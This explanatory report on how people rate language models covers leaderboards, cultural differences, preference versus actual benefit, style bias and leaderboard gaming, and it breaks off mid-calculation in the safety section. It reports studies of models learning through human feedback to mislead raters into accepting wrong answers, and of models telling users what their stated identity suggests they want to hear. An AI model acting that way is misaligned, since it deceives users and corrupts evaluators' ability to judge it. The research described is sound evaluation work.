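In late 2025, VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a "trust score" of 69%, up from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The article explained that the score measures how often a model ranked first for trust across demographic groups. It is easy to misread as the share of people who trusted the model, which could have changed much less.

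Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with HUMAINE's raters than on HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, where Petrova and colleagues found it ranked 13th. HELM ranks a different set of models, so the two positions aren't directly comparable. Still, success with HUMAINE's raters is clearly different from success on academic tests.

### Different winners on different dimensions

Several models ranked much higher on one dimension than on another. xAI's Grok 3 was second on task performance and reasoning, but eighth on both communication style and interaction fluidity. Mistral's Magistral Medium was second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. A single ranking would hide these differences, although a gap of a few places in the middle of the table may mean little.

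The paper contradicts itself about which model ranked first on communication style. In the results, Petrova and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro held the top position on all dimensions, but in the discussion they write that DeepSeek's V3 model led on communication style and was fifth on task performance.

Other reports support the second statement. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek V3 ranked first for communication style even after Gemini 3 Pro joined the leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have led on trust either. When Prolific released the first results in September 2025, it wrote that Grok 3 had a small statistical edge on trust, but advised caution because the measure was noisy. Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th* also reported that every demographic group ranked Grok 3 above Gemini on trust.

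Those leaderboards covered slightly different sets of models from the paper, so they aren't conclusive. But Gemini's lead seems secure on the overall winner measure, and probably on task performance and fluidity, where the models the paper singled out came second. Its lead on communication style and trust is doubtful.

### Why so many people called a tie on trust

Raters chose a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when picking an overall winner. Across about 24,000 comparisons, each model received an average of roughly 600 votes that weren't ties on trust and 1,500 on the overall winner. The trust ranking is therefore less precise, and it reflects the minority of conversations in which people saw a difference.

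Raters could have called a tie on trust and safety for several reasons, but the study recorded the same answer for all of them. Prolific's first release suggested that the models might be about equally safe, or that trust and safety didn't apply to many conversations. Someone who has just discussed football tactics with two models may have no reason to consider either of them more ethical. Raters could also have found both models untrustworthy, or been unable to tell. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, has a separate option for "both are bad".

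Prolific has published the votes along with each conversation's subject, so an analyst could easily check this by comparing tie rates on trust in conversations about health with those about sport. If ties are much rarer for health, many of the ties on other subjects probably meant "not applicable". Petrova and colleagues conclude that open-ended conversation is a poor way to assess trust and safety, and recommend scenarios built around sensitive topics or high-stakes advice.

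The mix of conversations affects the other dimensions as well. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, 10.5% as personal advice and 2.4% as technical assistance. It also rated 92.6% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for achieving the user's goal. If those ratings are roughly right, most tasks were too easy to separate strong models from mediocre ones, and raters had to decide on other grounds. The results provide little evidence of how the models would compare at debugging a large program or planning a complicated project.

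These classifications are approximate too. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports a classification of 116,000 conversations in which only about half were information seeking. People may have started using the models differently, or the newer classification may have drawn the boundaries differently.

### How much the raters' age mattered

Model rankings differed most by age. Petrova and colleagues report that a model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Older people also chose a tie more often on some measures. The tie rate rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over for the overall winner, and from 32% to 39% for task performance. It stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group for communication style.

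The researchers suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. Older people might also have asked easier questions, or been less willing to declare a winner when the difference was small. Since participants chose their own topics, the study can't separate these explanations. HUMAINE's formula handles this pattern poorly, because its group adjustments affect only which model people prefer, and the number $\nu$ is the same for all ages.

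Ranks would differ somewhat between groups even if every group had identical tastes. If each age bracket supplied a third of the votes, it would have about 570 comparisons per model, giving each win rate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. An error of that size could move a model by a few places when several models are nearly tied. Partial pooling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

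The difference between how much political groups and ethnic groups disagree is too small to take seriously. In September 2025, Prolific described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups. In the paper, which added one model and about 2,000 participants, political groups disagreed slightly more than ethnic groups. Age groups disagreed most both times, so that finding is more believable.

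Prolific later claimed that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure comes from an analysis of how much people wrote in optional comments. Prolific also found almost no relationship between demographics and judging style, such as whether a person prefers the same model on every dimension or accepts trade-offs. Neither analysis measures which models people prefer, so the claim doesn't contradict the paper.

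Small differences in individual preferences can also add up to a difference in rank. If 52% of one group and 48% of another prefer a certain model, knowing someone's group barely helps predict their vote. Across thousands of votes, though, the model could rank several places higher in the first group. Prolific reports this kind of difference between the US and the UK in its 2026 data. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US on average, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

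The US and the UK are culturally close, and the whole study was in English, so the finding that age matters more than ethnicity or politics could easily not hold elsewhere. According to Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals*, the wider pool includes people from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, but the core study is still limited to the US and the UK.

### The leaderboard after 2025

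The paper's ranking covers models available in 2025. The leaderboard has continued to grow, reaching 51 models in June 2026 and 54 in July. In an analysis that Prolific published in June, Gemini 2.5 Pro had dropped to fifth place, behind three newer Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Prolific also noted that the models at the top of the June leaderboard did reasonably well on every dimension, but only Claude Fable 5 came first on any of them, leading on interaction fluidity. Under this system, a model can evidently win overall by having no serious weakness.

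In July, more than 2,000 people tested OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models within a day of their release. Bhatia reports that the highest-ranked, Terra, entered the leaderboard in 27th place, behind several of OpenAI's older models and level with GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old. Terra was 14th on task performance but 29th on communication style. Across the leaderboard, roughly four in ten votes on task performance were ties, which limited how much a model could gain by being better at the task.

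Each of the new models had about 1,100 comparisons. Bhatia considers this enough to place a model in a tier but not to give it an exact rank, and describes Terra's position as "somewhere in the twenties". A simple win rate from that many comparisons has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The models in the 2025 study averaged about 1,700 comparisons each, which reduces the margin only to about 2.4 points, so its middle ranks deserve similar caution.

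## Do people from different cultures judge the same model differently?

HUMAINE reveals little about culture because its raters were all in the US and the UK. Other researchers have collected judgements from dozens of countries, and people in different places seem to rank models somewhat differently. It is unclear how much of this is due to culture, because the same differences can arise from how well a model handles the language, which topics people raise and the habits of a few raters.

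### Knowledge, values and feeling understood

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) worked with Indian health organisations to find out what people might ask a chatbot. One example is from someone with low blood pressure who wants to know whether they can fast for Shivratri, a Hindu festival.

"Cultural fit" could mean three things here: whether the model's answer is accurate about what the fast involves, whether it treats religious observance as a good reason to look for a safe way to fast or as an unnecessary risk, and whether the person feels that the model understood why the fast matters to them.

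Cultural knowledge is the easiest of these to test because the questions have checkable answers. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) reports that five fairly small open-weight models did well on several safety tasks but worse on Indian cultural knowledge. To study values, researchers usually compare a model's answers with survey responses from a country's population. Neither method requires people to use the model.

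Only people from a culture can say whether they feel understood, so the raters have to come from that culture. Hamna and colleagues cite earlier work by Hall and colleagues, which found that people from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotypical depictions of it as representative.

### PRISM

Most later work in this area builds on PRISM or criticizes it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. These participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked each of them to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

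Up to four models answered the participant's opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see, and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The dataset links every rating to the person's profile, so anyone can recalculate the model ranking for a particular group.

The rankings depended on who was asked. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

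Some of this is probably chance. Kirk and colleagues found that the top ten models were hard to separate with random samples of 100 people. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 40% of Kirk and colleagues' participants came from the US and the UK, which leaves fewer than 900 people for the rest of the world.

Ratings also depend on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. People in the US asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. A model could therefore rank differently in two regions because people there talked about different things. Topics don't explain all the disagreement, though, since people still differed when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

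Kirk and colleagues also found that no model won a majority. The most popular model in the US sample was the favourite about 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. They take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone, but it is weak evidence that people's tastes differ. Choosing at random among four answers would give each model 25%, and if several models were about equally good, the most popular one could easily stay below 50% even if everyone wanted the same thing.

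The other experiment is more convincing. It selected the model that a small group rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. In the US, models chosen by 100 white people suited the population as a whole slightly better than models chosen by a representative group of 100, but they suited non-white people worse, which the population average alone would not show.

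Kirk and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific. All of them spoke English, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample skews white, Western and educated. Someone in Japan who joins an English-language study on Prolific is probably not a typical Japanese user of language models.

### Disagreement within a country

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) addressed two of these weaknesses by using representative samples and local languages. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose one of four answers to each of 20 everyday requests.

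The researchers had chosen three of the answers to express opposing values or a balance between them. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. For someone struggling with a loss, one of the three chosen answers might draw on religious faith and another offer secular comfort. The main analysis used two scales from research on global values. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

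In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the middle of both scales, but many fell towards each corner. Models were much more alike. When 21 of them answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards the secular and individualist corner, and the models' range covered only 41% of people's scores.

The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers, but their average choices were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than those of any model. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which excluded many of the people who were happy with what a model normally writes.

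In pairwise comparisons, raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. HUMAINE and Chatbot Arena compare models' ordinary answers, so they may understate cultural disagreement when no model gives the answer that some people would have preferred.

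The team used the second method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the requests, so researchers can measure disagreement directly.

Developers can learn less from a national average when people within the country disagree. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B prefer a religious reply to news of a death, and everyone else prefers a secular one. The table shows how many people would get the reply they prefer under three policies.

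| | Country A | Country B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious reply for everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Each country's majority preference | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each person's own preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adapting a model to the individual user helps far more than adapting it to the user's country, which helps a little. A report that "people in country A prefer religious replies", though accurate, would mislead a developer about 40% of the users there.

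National differences still exist. Agarwal and colleagues used people's answers to a long survey about values to predict which of five countries they came from, and were right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many small differences add up to a recognisable national pattern, even if you can't tell much about where someone lives from any one answer.

### Ratings in other languages

Hamna and colleagues had native speakers write 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Then 23 native speakers judged answers from India's Sarvam-M, China's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They preferred Qwen3 overall, so local people don't always prefer a local model. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) similarly argues that regional models can be good at a local language but still lack cultural alignment. Hamna's raters judged accuracy from general knowledge, however, so their preference doesn't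 show that Qwen3 gave the safest advice.

GPT-4o, acting as an AI judge, preferred Sarvam-M. The AI judges were more lenient than the human raters, and their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human raters' scores, compared with 0.40 with each other. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), by contrast, native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave tutoring answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did. Researchers therefore can't use one standard correction to convert an AI judge's scores into native speakers' scores.

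In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese to rate how culturally appropriate answers were on a scale from 1 to 10. The resource contains 31,700 answers. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But the main group had only two Arab, two Chinese and five Japanese raters, and two people can't represent the Arab world even if they agree.

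*MENLO* covered far more languages, with native speakers from the relevant region rating each one. One question asked how to request a second helping politely at a family gathering. Agreement was again 0.84, but the raters had detailed instructions on what made an answer good, and the final score was the majority verdict of at least three people. Such instructions make sense for table manners, which follow conventions, but are less suitable for finding out whether tastes differ. They tell raters what to value, and taking a majority verdict then removes much of the remaining disagreement.

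Comparing languages is harder than studying one at a time. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, translated the same 20 requests from English into six languages and asked raters which of two answers sounded more human. The answers tied 2.5% of the time in Hindi and 95.1% of the time in French. French speakers are unlikely to be that indifferent to style. Only 15 people did the ratings across all seven languages, including English, so one person's reluctance to pick a winner could look like a national trait. On overall quality, answers tied 2.0% of the time in Hindi and 33.5% in Urdu, although the two languages are very similar in everyday speech.

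*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 52 models and 116 languages. The overall ranking hid large differences between language families. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last among users of Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Amharic.

These differences are probably exaggerated. The researchers produced rankings for groups with as few as 50 votes. Each vote compares two models, so 50 votes give each of the 52 models fewer than two comparisons on average, and a model that loses both can drop to the bottom. The researchers also measured how well each group's ranking predicted the same votes they had used to produce it, which overstates its accuracy, especially for small groups. Random groups of votes didn't produce such large gaps between models,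 but that is evidence against chance only if the random groups were equally small.

Ratings can also differ between languages for reasons other than culture. Arabic speakers might reject a model because its Arabic is clumsy, whatever values it expresses, or because they prefer a different layout. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines formatting, length and language in about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, because users may respond to presentation as well as substance. If a French ranking differed from an English one, part of the difference could come from how much each group likes bullet points.

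Differences look smaller between countries that share a language. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that raters of marketing ideas in Australia and the UK tended to prefer DeepSeek's chat model, while those in the US preferred OpenAI's o3, but most models were close together in all three countries. The gaps between the US and the UK in HUMAINE's later data were also modest.

### Should a model adapt?

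Some researchers want models to behave more like people in the user's country. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) tests this with CulturalPersonas, a set of 3,000 questions about everyday scenarios in Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the US. In one Brazilian scenario, a footballer misses a crucial shot and has to regain the team's trust. The possible responses range from openly admitting the mistake to avoiding eye contact and deflecting blame.

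Dey and colleagues told three small models to imagine they had been born and raised in each country studied, then compared the models' personality scores with those of people from that country who had taken a standard questionnaire. The models' scores were closer to the human ones on the CulturalPersonas test than on five existing tests. Averaged across models, the gap was 12 to 34% smaller on multiple-choice questions and 4 to 17% smaller when models wrote their own answers.

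The test used little human input. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and questions, and two students per country checked a sample of 50 of their country's 500 questions. Only 98 people supplied the Saudi personality scores. More importantly, nobody rated whether they would want to talk to these models. A Brazilian user may not want an assistant with the average Brazilian's personality.

The best argument for adapting models to different cultures is that no answer is culturally neutral. If models' ordinary answers lean secular and individualist, giving everyone the same answer favours people who already hold those values. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples based on survey answers from one country at a time. In blind comparisons, raters in India picked the adapted model's answer as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time, and raters in Japan did so 71% of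 the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which is close enough to an even split that it could be due to chance. The researchers used the 36 questions on which the two models differed most, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

But people may not want an answer just because it is typical of their culture. A young woman in Delhi might recognise advice to put her parents' wishes before her career as typically Indian, and find it useless for that reason. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that defaults to a country's average risks stereotyping people, and that matching some countries' views on gender could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. They asked raters only about typicality, so their study can't show whether raters wanted the adapted answers for themselves.

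Adapting to a user's culture can also mean telling them what they seem to want to hear. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes a model whose answers changed with the country a user claimed to come from, regardless of the language they wrote in, and calls this "sycophancy to stated identity". Among other models, switching from English to the named country's language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that writing in Spanish may produce the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries, which may not suit a user in any one of them.

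These objections apply much more to values than to knowledge. Knowing what people eat and drink during a Shivratri fast would help a model give better advice to anyone who asks about the fast, however religious they are. For values, a user's own words are usually a better guide than their nationality. The person with low blood pressure has already said they want to fast, so the model doesn't need to guess what Indians in general think about religion.

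## Do people prefer the answers that help them most?

Most of the studies so far recorded only what people thought of a model's answers. To find out whether the answers helped, researchers also have to measure an outcome, such as how long a task took or how much a student learned. Few experiments have measured both for the same people. In those that have, people's preferences often poorly predicted how much the answers helped them.

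### Programming

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others had a model that either answered questions in a chat window or suggested code as they typed (autocomplete). Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Here is how three of the models compared:

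| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, smaller version | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama, larger version | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

The larger version of CodeLlama, a coding model from Meta, saved about a minute per task, but people rated it less helpful than the smaller version, which saved no time. Each condition had only 25 to 35 people, so some of this could be chance. In the most reliable comparison, between people who used the two versions through chat, those with the larger one finished tasks 23% faster (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%) but copied code from its replies no more often.

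People had reasons to dislike the larger model. Its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the others', and many people complained that its autocomplete suggestions ignored the code they had already written. But after accepting a suggestion, people kept the larger model's code more often than the smaller one's, which is a better clue to its usefulness.

People can also misjudge whether AI is helping them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developers were allowed to use AI, though they never had to use it. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

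That slowdown is out of date. METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Becker and Rush work, began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). With AI, ten of the original developers took 18% less time on tasks, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% held back tasks for the same reason.

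People may still overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, even if it no longer slows them down. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speed.

Newer models seem to help more than older ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people trying to make a training program run faster took about 4.4 hours with Claude Fable 5 to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the experiment only compared two models, so it can't show whether anyone is three times faster than they would be without AI.

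### Learning and investing

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with teaching experience to compare a model with human tutors who taught maths word problems by text. The raters didn't know which was which, and they rated the model higher for engagement, empathy, conciseness and scaffolding (giving pupils enough support to do the work themselves). This is good evidence that the model looked like a good tutor, but it doesn't show that pupils learned more.

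*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured learning directly. In the study, 2,383 students spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Before and after, they answered questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by about as much as those with human tutors. In addition, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by the models. The experts clearly preferred some models' work, but students learned as much from some of the models that did badly in these comparisons as they did from human tutors.

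The experts' preferences may still have had some value. Each AI tutor taught only about 170 sessions, and students' gains varied so much that a difference of less than about 3.5 points between two tutors would have been hard to detect. The experts also judged written materials, while much of the teaching took place in conversation.

AI help during practice can hinder learning. Northcutt and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved students' performance in maths practice, but they did worse when they later worked alone. Students who rated the AI right after practice would probably have rated it highly.

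High approval and better learning sometimes occur together. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in UK classrooms approved the vast majority of the messages that Google's LearnLM model drafted, and AI-supported pupils did better on a new challenge. But these overall results alone don't show whether the messages tutors liked best taught pupils the most.

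In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues measured both which AI adviser people preferred and how well they ranked stocks after using each one. Each participant played an investor with set goals, discussed four stocks with an adviser, and ranked the stocks. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with an expert's. Thirty-one people tried both an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one. They were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.5 out of 7, against 4.9), but their rankings were closer to the expert's after talking to the conscientious one (a correlation of 0.26, against 0.12).

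The evidence for the preference is stronger than the evidence for the harm. Each person's correlation is very noisy because it is based on only four stocks, and a gap of 0.14 between two averages of about 30 people could easily be chance. In a companion experiment with 29 other people, the correlation was 0.31 when the adviser had a summary of the investor's goals and 0.11 when it didn't, though this gap could also be chance. People trusted the adviser's competence equally in both cases (5.7 out of 7). The adviser was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger one might give good advice in any style.

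### Length and formatting

Raters can see at once whether an answer is long, tidy and confident, but they often lack the time or knowledge to check whether it is right. This is why a clinician needs to check medical advice.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge decide which of the two answers in each of 10,000 English Chatbot Arena conversations had more of each trait on a list. They then measured how closely the voters' choices matched the judge's. A trait scores 0 if it has no relation to the votes and 1 if voters always choose the answer with more of it. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and length 0.16, ahead of factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10). Admitting uncertainty scored −0.05, meaning that answers with more of it were slightly more likely to lose.

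These traits overlap, since longer answers also tend to have more formatting. The AI judge may also be wrong about which answer is factually correct. Expertise seems to weaken the preference for length but not remove it, as length scored 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts in another dataset.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating each dimension separately, including accuracy, improved AI judges' evaluations, particularly on accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. Asking about accuracy separately presumably can't help much if raters don't check the facts.

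### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of a confident tone by telling models to answer some requests "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others in a cautious, uncertain tone. One group of raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third judged how assertive the answer was. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

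Raters missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Complex language didn't mislead them in the same way. Assertiveness correlated with the overall scores at 0.68, but this doesn't show that it raised the scores, because a good answer may also come across as more assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing when they looked for errors, so an independent check would have been more convincing.

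In another part of the study, one group of raters marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and another group scored the same answers by whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusing to answer, which lowered it most.

Training models on such judgements can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that post-training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers but didn't necessarily make the answers more correct. After this training, people's error rate in judging whether answers to a set of questions were right rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. With a more general training signal, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. A model trained on a more accurate signal misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the problem seems to come largely from rewarding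 answers for looking right.

### Adjusting for style

One response is to estimate how much style affects the votes and subtract that effect. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusted AI judges' rankings for answer length, which brought them closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) applied the same idea to the human votes.

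They added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. If models A and B have latent skills $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$, the version for length alone is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma z)}}$$

where $z$ is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their total length, and $\gamma$ is how much voters reward length. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. The regression estimates the skills and the style effects together from all the votes.

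Suppose model A writes 600 words and model B writes 200, so $z$ is 400/800 = 0.5. If $\gamma$ were 0.8, length would add 0.4 to A's advantage, and A would win about 60% of the time even if the models were equally skilled. The ordinary formula would attribute A's extra wins to skill, while the adjusted one attributes them to length.

The adjustment changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both small models, dropped below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and tone, the coefficient for length is 0.238 and the one for headers is 0.029. (LMArena is Arena's former name.)

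But the formula can't distinguish padding from useful detail. An answer to the ibuprofen question might be longer because it explains the risk of bleeding. Voters would be right to prefer it, but the formula could attribute their preference to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and better. Formatting can be useful too, since numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow.

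Adjusting for speed raises a similar difficulty. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. But Northcutt and colleagues found that in maths sessions with faster replies, students sent more messages, did more practice correctly and learned more. If faster replies caused some of that learning, adjusting for speed would hide a real advantage.

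Li and colleagues wrote that they hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, which could separate the effects of style from those of content. Without such trials, it is unclear whether a model that falls after the adjustment had padded its answers or given more thorough ones.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Developers have strong reasons to seek votes on Chatbot Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment now depended on the site's scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that the site's rules let some developers inflate their scores. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which develops competing models, and they began the study after noticing how rarely one of their models appeared on the site.

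"The Leaderboard Illusion" examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best score inflates it even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, but chance moves each measured score up or down by 10 points with equal probability. A developer who tests one version gets 1200 on average. A developer who tests two and publishes the higher score gets 1190 only if both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is then

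$$0.75 \times 1210 + 0.25 \times 1190 = 1205$$

If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gain would be about 6 points for two versions, 15 for ten and 20 for 27.

The researchers tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the gap was within the normal margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of that margin.

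The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Their summary instead gives about 100 points for ten versions. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Luck alone could plausibly account for Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually remove that gain.

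New votes wouldn't remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing a version that voters really do prefer. Arena considers this a good thing, because a benchmark should help developers find their best models. That makes sense if voters prefer the version that helps them most, but Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that they do.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but the version ranked on Chatbot Arena was a different, experimental one. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same requests. According to their AI judge, the Arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs and more enthusiastic in at least 95%. Its rank fell when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis. Anyone who chose the public model because of that ranking got a noticeably different assistant.

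Access to data was also unequal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge had scored that test, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

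Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test private versions under a policy it had published in March 2024. But it promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark their scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release.

### What votes measure well

People are much better judges of things they can see for themselves. Hosking and colleagues' raters agreed far more about whether a model had refused to answer (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it had made a factual error (0.64). When the researchers included answers that belonged to a different request, raters scored them lower more than 97% of the time. Readers are also the best judges of whether an explanation was clear to them. Someone who asked for a two-line email and got two pages can see the problem without any expertise.

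Votes can also reflect wishes that a general rule, such as "always be cheerful", would miss. On Chatbot Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people had asked the model to roast them.

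## Can ordinary users judge whether a model is safe?

HUMAINE's raters called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons. They may have often missed dangerous advice, which would make them poor judges of safety, but the models may also have been equally safe, or the conversations may seldom have involved danger.

### How many ties should there be?

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 8% of the conversations were about health, and roughly one in five of those received a high-risk rating. The faults included unsafe doses, missing warnings and failure to refer someone to a professional.

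By that measure, high-risk health advice appears in about 1.5% of all conversations. It might be more common in HUMAINE. Health and wellbeing was the most prominent subject across more than 40,000 HUMAINE conversations, according to *AI's biggest blind spot isn't politics, it's your health*, a TechRadar article by a Prolific researcher. But nearly half of the health discussions were about things like fitness plans and nutrition.

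Now imagine raters with perfect medical knowledge who vote only on danger. If each of two models gives high-risk advice in 20% of health conversations, independently of the other, the chance that exactly one of them does so is

$$2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

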